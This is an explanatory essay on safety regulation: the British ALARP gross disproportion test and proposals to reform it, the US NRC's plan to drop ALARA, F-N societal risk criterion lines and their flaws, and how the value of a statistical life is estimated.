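The judgment puts the burden of proof on the owner, who must show that a measure costs too much. The word "gross" also means that owners must sometimes pay more for a measure than the harm it prevents is worth. A handrail that costs £110,000 and prevents £100,000 worth of harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under *Edwards* the owner must install it because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. HSE describes this as a bias on the side of safety.

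HSE also specifies which costs and benefits to count. Costs include installation, maintenance and lost production, less any savings the measure brings. A company's ability to afford the measure is not considered, since a struggling firm would otherwise owe its workers less protection than a rich one. If a measure moves the same hazard from one group to another, as when a fan blows fumes out of a workshop and towards the neighbours, the employer must subtract the new risk from the benefit.

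The result also depends on the starting point of the comparison. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, and to expect the employer to choose the safest option whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose a £100,000 alarm would prevent £400,000 worth of harm, and a £2 million automatic shutdown system would prevent £450,000 worth. If "gross" means more than ten times the benefit, the shutdown system passes, because its cost is about 4.4 times its benefit. But it costs £1.9 million more than the alarm and prevents only £50,000 more harm, a ratio of 38. An employer that had already fitted the alarm could therefore refuse the shutdown system, while one starting with neither could not.

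### The disproportion factor

Analysts express the test as a formula. An employer must adopt a measure if:

cost < disproportion factor × value of the harm prevented

For deaths, the value of the harm prevented is:

people exposed × yearly cut in each person's risk × years × value of preventing one death

A factor of 1 gives an ordinary cost-benefit test, and a higher factor makes more measures compulsory. The value of preventing a death is itself contested. HSE put it at about £1.65 million in 2008.

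HSE has never adopted a formula for the factor, and tells its staff to argue for its size from the circumstances of each case. However, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, gives a factor of at least 1, "and possibly at least 2", for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Between these levels, inspectors use their professional judgement.

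HSE explained the lower figure by saying that a factor below 1 would be a bias against safety. It gave much less support for the upper one. The withdrawn guidance for chemical sites states only that a value of 10 "has been suggested" and that it was still unclear how the factor should change as risk rises. Fingleton reports a similar practice in the nuclear industry, where people have taken the factor to be 10 at ONR's upper level of risk and 1 at its lower one.

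### A worked example

Suppose 100 people live beside a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it in any year, which is HSE's maximum for the public. A new containment system would cut each person's risk by 9 in 100,000 a year and last 25 years. It would cost £2 million. The expected number of deaths it prevents is:

100 × 0.00009 × 25 = 0.225

At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is 0.225 × £2 million = £450,000. The cost is about 4.4 times the benefit.

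| Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend | Decision on the £2 million system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £450,000 | The company may refuse |
| 3 | £1.35 million | The company may refuse |
| 10 | £4.5 million | The company must install it |

The calculation does not discount future benefits, so a death prevented in the twenty-fifth year counts as much as one prevented in the first. Many analysts give later benefits less weight, which would make the system look worse.

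Because the residents are at the limit for the public, HSE's figures imply a factor of at least 10, and the company must pay for the system. Suppose the 100 people are workers at the plant instead. Their risk is still 1 in 10,000, but the limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, so they are well inside the middle region and an inspector has to pick a factor. The company may refuse to install the system if the inspector picks 4, but must install it if the inspector picks 5. The engineering, the number of people and the expected deaths are the same in every version.

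### What could justify a factor above 1

One possible justification is that risk estimates are uncertain. HSE warns inspectors that an estimate of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the containment system prevented five times as many deaths as predicted, its benefit would be £2.25 million and it would pass even at a factor of 1. The estimate could just as easily be too high, but that error wastes the company's money, whereas an estimate that is too low leads to deaths. HSE argues that the consequences of imprecision become more serious as the risk rises, and that a higher factor partly compensates for this.

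Uncertainty supports some margin for error, but it does not explain why the factor varies as it does. HSE applies its figures to "cautious best estimates" of risk, which may already contain a margin. It also acknowledges that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely accidents with severe consequences, so a factor meant to correct for uncertainty would be highest for those accidents. HSE's factor instead rises with the level of risk, so well-documented falls by roofers could be given a higher factor than a rare explosion that nobody has observed. HSE has a separate precautionary rule for such poorly understood dangers, under which a cost-benefit analysis may not be enough to rule out a safety measure.

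Another justification is that those who create risks are responsible for managing them. Britain's safety laws rest on this principle, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. The residents in the example gain little from the plant, and the company could have built it elsewhere or not at all. That is a good reason to make the company prove its case and pay for the containment system. It is a weaker reason to make the company pay more than the harm is worth, because a company that pays for safety up to a factor of 1 already bears the cost. The principle is also weaker when someone else ends up paying, and Fingleton argues that consumers and taxpayers bear much of the cost of excessive nuclear safety measures.

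The need to protect the people in most danger best explains why the factor rises, and it is also the strongest reason for fixed limits on individual risk. If 10,000 people in a distant town each had a yearly risk of 1 in a million, a measure that cut that risk by 9 in 10 million for 25 years would prevent 0.225 deaths, the same number as the measure for the 100 residents. The company must spend up to £4.5 million on the residents, at a factor of 10, but only up to £450,000 on the town, at a factor of 1. Someone who counted only expected deaths would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

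Giving priority to the people in most danger can mean preventing fewer deaths overall. If a public body has a fixed safety budget, £4.5 million spent on the residents prevents 0.225 deaths, while the same sum spent on measures costing £2 million per death prevented would prevent 2.25. A private company might otherwise keep the money, in which case spending it on the residents takes protection from nobody else. None of the three arguments supports a factor of 10 any more than a factor of 5 or 20, so an official who uses 10 is choosing how much extra weight to give the people most at risk.

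### Baker v Quantum and the Nuclear Regulatory Review

British judges disagree about whether the disproportion must be gross. In *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". He was discussing the Factories Act 1961, which, like the 1974 Act, uses the phrase "reasonably practicable". He thought an employer simply had to show that he had done all that was reasonably practicable. Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether the remark binds other courts. He also finds the older cases inconsistent, since some early judgments asked only whether precautions were disproportionate to the risk. HSE's guidance still requires the disproportion to be gross.

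Fingleton's taskforce recommended in November 2025 that the government settle the matter by replacing gross disproportion with proportion. Regulations under the 1974 Act would list what to consider:

- the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant official guidance
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity

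The taskforce gave several reasons in its review. It found the law unclear and wanted operators to use more cost-benefit analysis, which is difficult if nobody knows what ratio the law requires. It argued that no other country uses gross disproportion, and noted that the International Commission on Radiological Protection refers to "proportionate" decisions. It also believed that British regulation had led to expensive measures with almost no benefit. During the approval of the same boiling water reactor, for example, the designers added ventilation filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

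The filter example is a doubtful argument against gross disproportion. If the figure refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert, the filters reduced a person's dose by 0.0001 millisieverts a year. At 5% per sievert, that lowers the yearly risk of death by 5 in a billion, which is worth one penny a year at £2 million per death prevented. A disproportion factor of 10 would raise this to ten pence a year for each person exposed. The existing test would not have required the filters unless they were cheap or protected an enormous number of people. Fingleton himself reports that operators make most of their ALARP arguments without numbers, and often add a safety measure because they expect that to be easier than challenging the regulator. A new legal test would not change this unless operators began to do the calculation and regulators accepted the answer.

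The strongest objection to the proposal is that it would remove the bias towards safety without specifying a replacement. "Proportionate" might mean a factor of 1, in which case the company in the example could refuse to install the containment system and leave its neighbours at the maximum tolerable risk. Or a court might give extra weight to the high level of risk, as the list permits, and reach the same result as before. Operators would not know which interpretation applied until somebody brought a case.

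The last item on the list would change the law less obviously, by letting an operator argue that a safety measure would stop a desirable activity from going ahead. HSE does not currently allow an employer to count a project's financial viability as a cost, and makes only a rare exception when a measure would defeat the essential purpose of a business. A power station might be valuable enough to justify the extra risk, but the people exposed to that risk may not be the ones who benefit.

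The change could also reach far beyond nuclear sites, because the 1974 Act covers ordinary workplaces. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) also expected important effects outside the nuclear industry. He was writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, which had an interest in the outcome because it had proposed a substantively identical test to the taskforce.

The Adam Smith Institute, a campaigning think tank, goes further in *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* and proposes scrapping ALARP altogether, arguing that it gave no incentive to weigh safety against cost or time. But the test in *Edwards* consists of exactly that weighing. The institute's better point is that regulators take the blame for an accident but do not bear the costs of the delays they cause.

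The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its plan departs from this one. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation rather than replace it, and to maintain the present level of protection. Their summary reverses the test by describing a benefit that is grossly disproportionate to the cost. A definition that included a number could settle cases like the £2 million containment system in advance, while a purely verbal one might leave inspectors choosing between 4 and 5 as they do now.

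Ministers said they would consult by summer 2026 and finish by the end of the year. No consultation on the definition appears to have opened by early October. By then, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to Wangmo. For now, the 1974 Act is unchanged, *Edwards* remains the leading case, and the standing of Lord Mance's remark is unresolved.

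### The American proposal

The American equivalent of ALARP for radiation is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". Facilities must keep doses below fixed limits and then reduce them further where that is reasonable. In 2015 three petitions asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abandon both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. As The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* reports, the commission refused after about six years of review, finding no convincing evidence of a dose below which radiation is harmless.

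In July 2026 the commission proposed dropping ALARA but keeping the model. It had considered only clarifying the word "reasonable" but decided that this would not end the confusion, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It also rejected a simple pass-or-fail limit, because the evidence did not support treating any dose as categorically safe. Its proposed replacement is a "graded approach" that would require facilities to take more precautions as doses rise. As under existing rules, workers expected to receive more than 1 millisievert a year would need training, and employers would have to monitor the doses of those expected to receive more than 5 millisieverts.

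For members of the public, the proposal still includes a cost test. An operator could ignore projected doses below 0.25 millisieverts a year, a quarter of the public limit. At or above that level, it could compare the cost of a protective measure with the dose it prevents, using a value such as $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is one rem, or 10 millisieverts, received by one person. At a risk of 5% per sievert, that dose carries a 0.0005 chance of death, so $5,200 per person-rem implies about $10.4 million for each death prevented. This comparison is an ordinary cost-benefit test with a factor of 1.

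Nieh, the commission's chairman, compared ALARA to a rule that tells motorists to drive below the speed limit and also "as slow as reasonably achievable". In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the radiation physicist Emily Caffrey similarly objects that people disagree about what is reasonable. The complaint is fair, but the commission could address it by telling operators how much to spend per unit of dose, without abolishing the duty. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, fears that companies would lose their incentive to maintain protective practices. In Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former officials called the changes "deeply flawed" and wanted the commission to redo or abandon them.

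The standard annual dose limits would stay the same, but the proposal would make exceptions easier to get. Some workers could receive up to twice the annual limit of 50 millisieverts in one year if they stayed within a five-year total, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case. Existing sites might change little at first because they could keep their current programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

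The rule was not final in early October 2026. The public comment period had closed on 31 August, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA.

The proposal would make the most difference to small doses that are cheap to avoid. Suppose a new reactor would give its nearest neighbour 0.2 millisieverts a year, and a few hundred dollars' worth of shielding would halve the dose. On the linear model, which the commission still accepts, the shielding would lower that person's yearly risk of death by 5 in a million. Under ALARA the operator would have to consider the shielding, but under the proposed approach it would not need to analyse the dose,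 because 0.2 millisieverts is below 0.25 millisieverts.

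## Societal risk curves and accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk and ALARP calculations based on average deaths do not become stricter when a single accident could kill many people. In 1963, water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people. HSE called it the worst post-war accident in Western Europe. A dam can meet every limit on individual risk and still could cause a disaster of this size.

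Individual limits also don't account for a town growing around a hazard. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, explains that HSE's advice on new housing near chemical sites considered the people who would move in but not those already living nearby. Suppose a chlorine tank exposes everyone in a district to a risk of 1 in a million a year. A council approves an estate for 500 people, then another, until 10,000 people live there. Each resident's risk is still 1 in a million, but the worst accident could kill twenty times as many people as when there was only one estate.

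### The F-N curve and the criterion line

Regulators who want to account for accidents that kill many people usually use an F-N curve. N is a number of deaths, and F is the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. To draw the curve, an engineer lists the accidents a plant could have and estimates the frequency and number of deaths for each. The engineer then adds up the frequencies, starting from the deadliest accident. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary plant.

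| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency per year | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Fire | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00051 |
| Leak | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00551 |

The regulator compares the plant's curve with a criterion line, which gives the highest frequency permitted for each number of deaths. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, the curve should in principle not exceed the line at any point. Most criterion lines have the form:

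F(N) = C / N^a

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. Doubling C allows accidents of every size to happen twice as often. The exponent a determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. With an exponent of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with an exponent of 2, a hundred times rarer. Engineers plot the formula on logarithmic axes, where it is a straight line that is steeper for a higher exponent.

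An exponent of 1 is neutral about accident size, because frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line. An exponent above 1 is stricter on large accidents than on small ones. Engineering models and accident records can supply the plant's curve, but somebody has to choose C and a.

### Two plants with the same expected deaths

Suppose plant A has an accident once in 100 years that kills one person, and plant B has one once in 10,000 years that kills 100. Each causes 0.01 deaths a year on average. Britain has published one point for a criterion line, under which an accident that kills 50 people or more should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. For a line through that point, C = 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01 if the exponent is 1, and C = 50² × 0.0002 = 0.5 if the exponent is 2.

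| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per accident | 1 | 100 |
| Frequency per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Limit if a = 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Limit if a = 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |

Both plants are exactly on the limit when the exponent is 1. When it is 2, plant A passes with a fiftieth of the permitted frequency, and plant B fails with twice the permitted frequency.

The steeper line is stricter for accidents that kill more than 50 people but more lenient for smaller ones, and it would allow a plant to kill one person every two years. To add protection against disasters without relaxing the rules for small accidents, a regulator therefore has to lower C as well as raise the exponent.

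An exponent of 2 also gives large accidents much more weight, treating one accident that kills 100 people as equivalent to 10,000 accidents that each kill one. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* converts this into money at 7 million Swiss francs per death. The accident that kills 100 people would then count as a loss of 70 billion francs, of which only 0.7 billion is for the deaths themselves. With an exponent of 3, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as a loss of 7,000 trillion francs, more than seventy times the yearly output of the world economy. Høj recommends estimating the indirect effects of a large accident directly instead of representing them with an exponent.

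### Limits in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong

The British point comes from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which traces it to Canvey Island, an area of heavy industry on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger that the installations there posed to nearby residents, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. This political decision about one place turned the engineers' estimate of the risk into a limit, which an official committee on dangerous substances later endorsed for transport.

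HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. It says the point applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The 2001 document leaves the exponent open. In later guidance for inspectors of chemical sites, since withdrawn, HSE assumed an exponent of 1 and put the broadly acceptable level a hundred times below the upper line. HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, although it encouraged companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

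Those inspectors worked with a region labelled "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable". Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, suggest that the change of name reflects enforcement policy. In their work as safety consultants, they found that companies treated the two terms the same in practice.

The Dutch line for industrial sites is 0.001/N², and it starts at ten deaths. Dutch policymakers chose an exponent of 2 because they wanted the permitted frequency to fall faster than the number of deaths rises. A 2004 decree made the line a reference value, so local authorities could approve a plan that exceeded it, but they had to justify the decision.

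Hong Kong uses two lines, the upper one at 0.001/N, with an ALARP region between them. The Hong Kong Planning Department also describes a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, intended to avoid disasters that kill more people than that. Beyond the cut-off, an accident must be rarer than once in a billion years. No exponent could produce this sudden drop, which treats an accident with 1,001 deaths as different in kind from one with 999. A government committee adopted the lines as guidelines for judging hazardous sites and nearby development. If an existing site does not meet them, the committee considers measures to lower the risk.

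| Deaths | Britain (0.01/N) | Netherlands (0.001/N²) | Hong Kong (0.001/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in a million a year |

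For accidents that kill 50 people or more, the Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British one. The lower value of C accounts for a factor of 10 and the higher exponent for a factor of 50. Plant B, which is exactly on the British limit, would exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of 1,000.

Some of the gap may reflect the limits' different purposes. HSE proposed its point with existing sites in mind, such as a chemical works next to a housing estate. It pointed out that refusing permission for new houses is fairly cheap compared with altering an existing site. For new housing near a chemical site, it therefore used stricter criteria that started from individual risk. It normally advised against a significant development if a typical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, and raised no safety objection if the risk would be below 1 in a million. Between these levels,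 it also considered the size of the development and how vulnerable the residents would be.

The countries may also calculate risk differently. Two analysts can get different results for the same plant if they use different models of how a gas cloud spreads. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that the Netherlands standardised its method for this reason, considering it more important for results to be comparable than correct in absolute terms. A plant that fails the Dutch test might therefore have a higher or lower calculated risk under British assumptions, regardless of where each country sets its limit.

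### Whether people want extra protection against disasters

People often defend an exponent above 1 by saying that the public finds one large accident worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. HSE suggested in 1992 that people may expect more protection from hazards with large consequences that nobody could escape, and the dread ratings in the 1978 Oregon study are consistent with this. But someone can dread plane crashes more than car crashes and still think that saving a life is worth the same in either case.

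In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew on several empirical studies to argue against any formula that measures an accident's harm by its death toll alone. In their view, people also treat an accident as a signal of future danger. A train crash may kill many people without causing much alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may alarm a whole country if it suggests that engineers do not understand the technology. Applying an exponent to the number of deaths cannot capture this difference, because it gives the train crash more weight.

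In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), a study for London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked members of the public to compare deaths in a large Underground accident with deaths in smaller ones, and deaths on the Underground with deaths on the road. The study found no support for valuing a life more highly because many people die at once. But respondents valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the road, partly because passengers have less control than drivers.

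Christoph Rheinberger reached a similar conclusion in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010). He gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks in which they chose between possible accidents with 1 to 100 deaths. Neither group gave extra weight to the rarer, larger accidents.

HSE commissioned its own reviews. O'Donnell reports that the first found little evidence that society is averse to accidents simply because they kill many people. It did find that people react more strongly to accidents that they dread, that suggest more will follow, or that they can blame on a company or the government. The second review found some support for considering the size of an accident in the overall decision, but on balance advised against including it in the calculation of risk.

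This evidence counts against using an exponent of 2 to represent what the public wants, at least for accidents with up to about 100 deaths. It is less relevant to an accident that kills several thousand people and destroys a town, where the survivors also lose their neighbours, their employers and perhaps the local hospital. A regulator could reasonably want extra protection against such an accident, but the reason would be the additional harm, which the regulator could estimate separately, as Høj recommends.

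### Evans and Verlander's objection

Criterion lines have another problem, even with an exponent of 1. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent decisions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because a plant passes or fails at the single point where its curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it by most. The rest of the curve makes no difference. Høj illustrates this with two systems that are both exactly on the line 0.01/N. The first has one kind of accident and causes 0.01 deaths a year on average. The second has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve touches the line at every whole number. Its average number of deaths is the sum of F(N) over all these sizes:

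0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 deaths a year

The second system kills 7.5 times as many people on average, but the criterion line ranks the two as equally tolerable.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two systems. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument with a measure of how close a system comes to its limit:

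v = the largest value of F(N) ÷ limit(N)

A system is just tolerable if v is 1 and intolerable if v is higher. If two systems are each just tolerable, the combined system should also be just tolerable when its limit is the sum of the two separate limits.

Plants A and B fail this test. Each has a limit of 0.01/N, so the combined limit is 0.02/N. For accidents that kill at least one person, the two frequencies total 0.0101, against a limit of 0.02. For accidents that kill 100, the frequency is 0.0001, against a limit of 0.0002. The combined value of v is therefore about 0.5, although each plant is exactly at its own limit. Evans and Høj's example, with accidents that kill 10 and 100 people, gives 0.55.

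Two plants that fail separately can even pass when assessed together. If both plants had accidents 50% more often, each would exceed its own limit by half, but their combined frequencies would be 0.01515 and 0.00015, both within the combined limit. This happens because the plants reach their limits at different sizes of accident. Plant B has no small accidents, so its unused allowance for them offsets plant A's excess.

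Evans and Verlander propose minimising the expected disutility, or average harm, of accidents. If harm is measured by the number of deaths, each plant causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year and the pair causes 0.02, so the verdict is the same whether a regulator assesses the plants separately or together. The regulator could still give large accidents extra weight under this rule, but would have to state the weights.

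Defenders of criterion lines reply that an average discards useful information. An average of 0.01 deaths a year could come from many small accidents or one possible disaster, and an F-N curve shows which. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that the method had drawbacks, but called it a helpful tool "if used sensibly". O'Donnell lists no significant disadvantages for the curves, and says a 1998 paper by I. L. Hirst considered the objection. These replies support drawing the curve, but Evans and Verlander object only to using a criterion line to decide whether a plant passes.

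A better defence is that a regulator may just want to cap the chance of a disaster at any one site. The regulator could then accept that the verdict depends on how companies group their plants, just as a weight limit for each lorry does not limit the total weight on a road. But a regulator who takes this view can no longer claim that the line measures how tolerable a plant's risks are overall.

HSE's inspectors partly adopted the alternative in their now-withdrawn guidance for chemical sites. They preferred the average number of deaths as a guide, because researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. HSE derived its upper boundary from the British point and an exponent of 1, and printed it as 75,000, apparently meaning deaths per million years. That is 0.075 a year, the same figure as for Høj's second system. Plants A and B are exactly on the line from which HSE calculated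 this boundary, but they cause 0.01 deaths a year, so they would be well below it.

### One site, an industry or a country

Every criterion line applies to some unit, and the choice of unit can decide whether an activity passes. HSE's point applies to a "single major industrial activity". A long-distance pipeline counts as one activity, as does a railway route used for dangerous goods, and so do all the chemical units that a single company runs on the same site.

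Suppose a company has ten chlorine tanks on one site, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people. The chance of such an accident at the site is about 1 in 1,000 per year, five times the British limit. If the company sells the tanks to ten separate companies, each with its own fenced site, the risk at each site is half the limit and all ten sites pass, even though the danger to people living nearby hasn't changed.

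The British point comes from ministers' judgement of the risk from a group of installations at Canvey Island, but HSE applies it to one company's site. If several neighbouring sites were each at the limit, their combined risk would be several times higher than the risk that ministers called just tolerable.

The differences are larger across a whole country. According to O'Donnell, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the British point. Fifty sites at the limit would together have an accident of this size about once in 100 years, so the expected rate for these sites was higher. If all 1,400 sites were at the limit, Britain could expect such an accident about once every three and a half years. Few governments would be content with that rate, even though every site would meet the criterion.

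F-N curves can describe a whole industry as well as a single site. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses them to compare the frequency and severity of fatal rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. These curves are useful for comparing forms of transport, but it makes no sense to check them against a limit set for a single chemical works, because they cover far more activity.

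Companies have the opposite problem when they assess one possible accident at a time, such as overfilling a petrol tank. If each accident could use the whole limit, the total risk at a site with ten possible accidents might be ten times the limit. Stanley and colleagues report that companies usually allow each accident a tenth of the limit, assuming that a site has about ten of similar size. They describe this as a rough rule that will often be wrong. A site with thirty such accidents could follow the rule and still have a total risk three times the limit.

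If a planning authority gives extra weight to large accidents, developers have another reason to split a project into several applications, a tactic O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose the authority measures the harm of an accident by the square of the number of deaths, and a proposed estate would put 100 people in the path of an explosion. The estate scores 100² = 10,000 as one application, but 10 × 10² = 1,000 in total as ten applications for 10 people each. The authority can prevent this by counting everyone who already lives nearby when it assesses each application, or by using an exponent of 1, so that the estate scores 100 either way.

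## The value of a statistical life

Whether ALARP requires a £2 million containment system depends on the monetary value placed on preventing a death, which economists call the value of a statistical life (VSL). HSE used about £1.65 million in 2008, and the NRC's 2026 proposal on radiation implies about $10.4 million. Economists estimate the VSL from how much money people will give up for a small cut in their own risk of death, but officials have to decide whose money to count and how to treat people who have less of it.

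Economists had often valued a life by the earnings lost at death, which gave a pensioner's life almost no value. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) asked instead what people would pay to make death slightly less likely. He predicted that if a six-year-old girl needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas, strangers would send in a flood of small donations. But if Massachusetts hospitals declined for lack of a sales tax and a few more patients died, he expected hardly anyone to donate. Those patients would be as real as the girl, but nobody would know beforehand who they were. A "statistical life" is the life of one of these unknown people.

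### What the figure means

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard example. In a group of 100,000 people, each person says how much they would pay to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. If everyone's risk fell by that much, one fewer person in the group should die that year, and together the group would pay $10 million for it.

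VSL = payment per person ÷ cut in each person's risk

$100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

The $10 million is a sum of small payments for small reductions in risk, not an estimate of what anyone would pay to escape certain death. To escape certain death, a member of the group might pay everything he owned, whether that was $5,000 or $50 million, and most people would refuse to be killed at any price. The figure also leaves out what a person is worth to friends and family, and it does not indicate what damages a court should award after a death. EPA uses it for regulations that typically cut a person's yearly risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000.

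British officials use the term "value of a prevented fatality" for much the same thing. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for appraising spending, states that this figure "is not the value of a life" and that officials should not use it in emergencies or rescues. For example, a mine owner might use such a figure to decide whether a roof support is worth its cost, but should not use it to decide when to stop digging for trapped miners.

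EPA worries that the American term, "value of a statistical life" (VSL), reminds people of a mugger demanding "Your money or your life". In 2010 it proposed quoting a price per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of death. A VSL of $10 million would become $10 per micro-risk, the same price in different units.

### Estimates from wages

Most American estimates come from the labour market. Viscusi (1993) traces the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that employers have to pay more for risky or unpleasant work. A simple comparison of wages would not reveal this extra pay, because roofers earn less than lawyers despite the danger. Economists therefore use a statistical model to separate the effect of danger from those of education, experience, region and other influences on pay:

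yearly wage = effect of other influences + (b × yearly risk of death)

The number b is the VSL. If otherwise similar workers earn $1,000 more a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, then b is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million.

*The Value of Life* (2004), by the Vanderbilt economist Kip Viscusi, is one of the best-known studies of this kind. It used a federal census of fatal work injuries to calculate death rates for 720 combinations of industry and occupation, then compared them with workers' pay. It estimated the value of a statistical life at $4.7 million for the whole sample, $7 million for male manual workers and $8.5 million for female manual workers. All three figures came from the same data, so an agency that wants one number has to decide which workers should represent everyone else.

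Estimates also depend on the choice of model. Mrozek and Taylor (2002) pooled earlier wage studies in *What Determines the Value of Life?* and estimated a range of $1.5 million to $2.5 million in 1998 dollars, considerably lower than the estimates in many previous reviews. They argued that many studies had mistaken pay differences between industries for extra pay for danger. An oil refinery may pay well because it is profitable or has a strong union, and a model that leaves out these factors will attribute the extra pay to the risk of an explosion.

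Other errors push the estimate down. People who don't mind danger are more likely to take dangerous jobs, and they accept less extra pay for them. Workers who don't know the death rate in their trade, or who have no other employer to choose, also can't demand extra pay. Children and retired people don't appear in the wage data, although air pollution rules protect many of them.

### Estimates from surveys

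A survey can include people of any age and describe the exact risk that interests a regulator. For *Age, Health, and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (2002), Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues questioned 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario. A computer program used pictures to explain the probabilities and tested whether people understood them. Participants then said how much they would pay to reduce their risk of dying over ten years by 1 in 1,000 or by 5 in 1,000.

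One survey asked participants what they would pay for two reductions in their risk of death, one five times as large as the other. If people valued risk consistently, they would pay about five times as much for the larger reduction, and both answers would give the same value of a statistical life (VSL). Instead, the smaller reduction gave a VSL of about 3.8 million Canadian dollars and the larger one about 1.2 million, because participants were willing to pay only about 1.6 times as much for the larger reduction. Many surveys have this problem, and it leaves a regulator with no obvious way to choose between the two figures. People also answer without having to pay, and may never have thought about such small probabilities before.

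The wording of a survey also affects the result, because people usually demand several times more money to accept an additional risk than they would pay to remove one. Asking people who live near a factory what they would pay for cleaner air presupposes that they have no right to it. If they do have that right, the survey should ask how much the factory would have to pay them to give it up, and their answer would usually be higher.

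HM Treasury considers surveys less reliable than observed choices, and tells officials to use surveys only when they lack robust evidence of what people do. Yet the value the government places on a year of healthy life comes from surveys.

### The official figures

| Body | Value | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million per death prevented | 2025 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | $7.4 million per death prevented | 2006 |
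| UK Treasury | £70,000 per year of life in full health | 2020–21 |

The first figure comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates the figure for inflation and growth in real incomes. EPA tells its analysts to update its own figure to the year of the analysis, and inflation alone would raise it to about $12 million in 2025. A measure that costs $13 million and prevents one death would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at the Department of Transportation but fail one at EPA, unless EPA also adjusted for higher incomes.

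EPA values a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, based on 26 studies (21 of wages and five surveys) that it used in a 1997 report to Congress. In 2004 its air pollution office switched to $6.6 million in the same dollars, based on three newer reviews. The agency later went back to the old value because the new one had not been through scientific peer review. It has been working on new guidance since its science advisers reported in 2011, and still recommends the old value.

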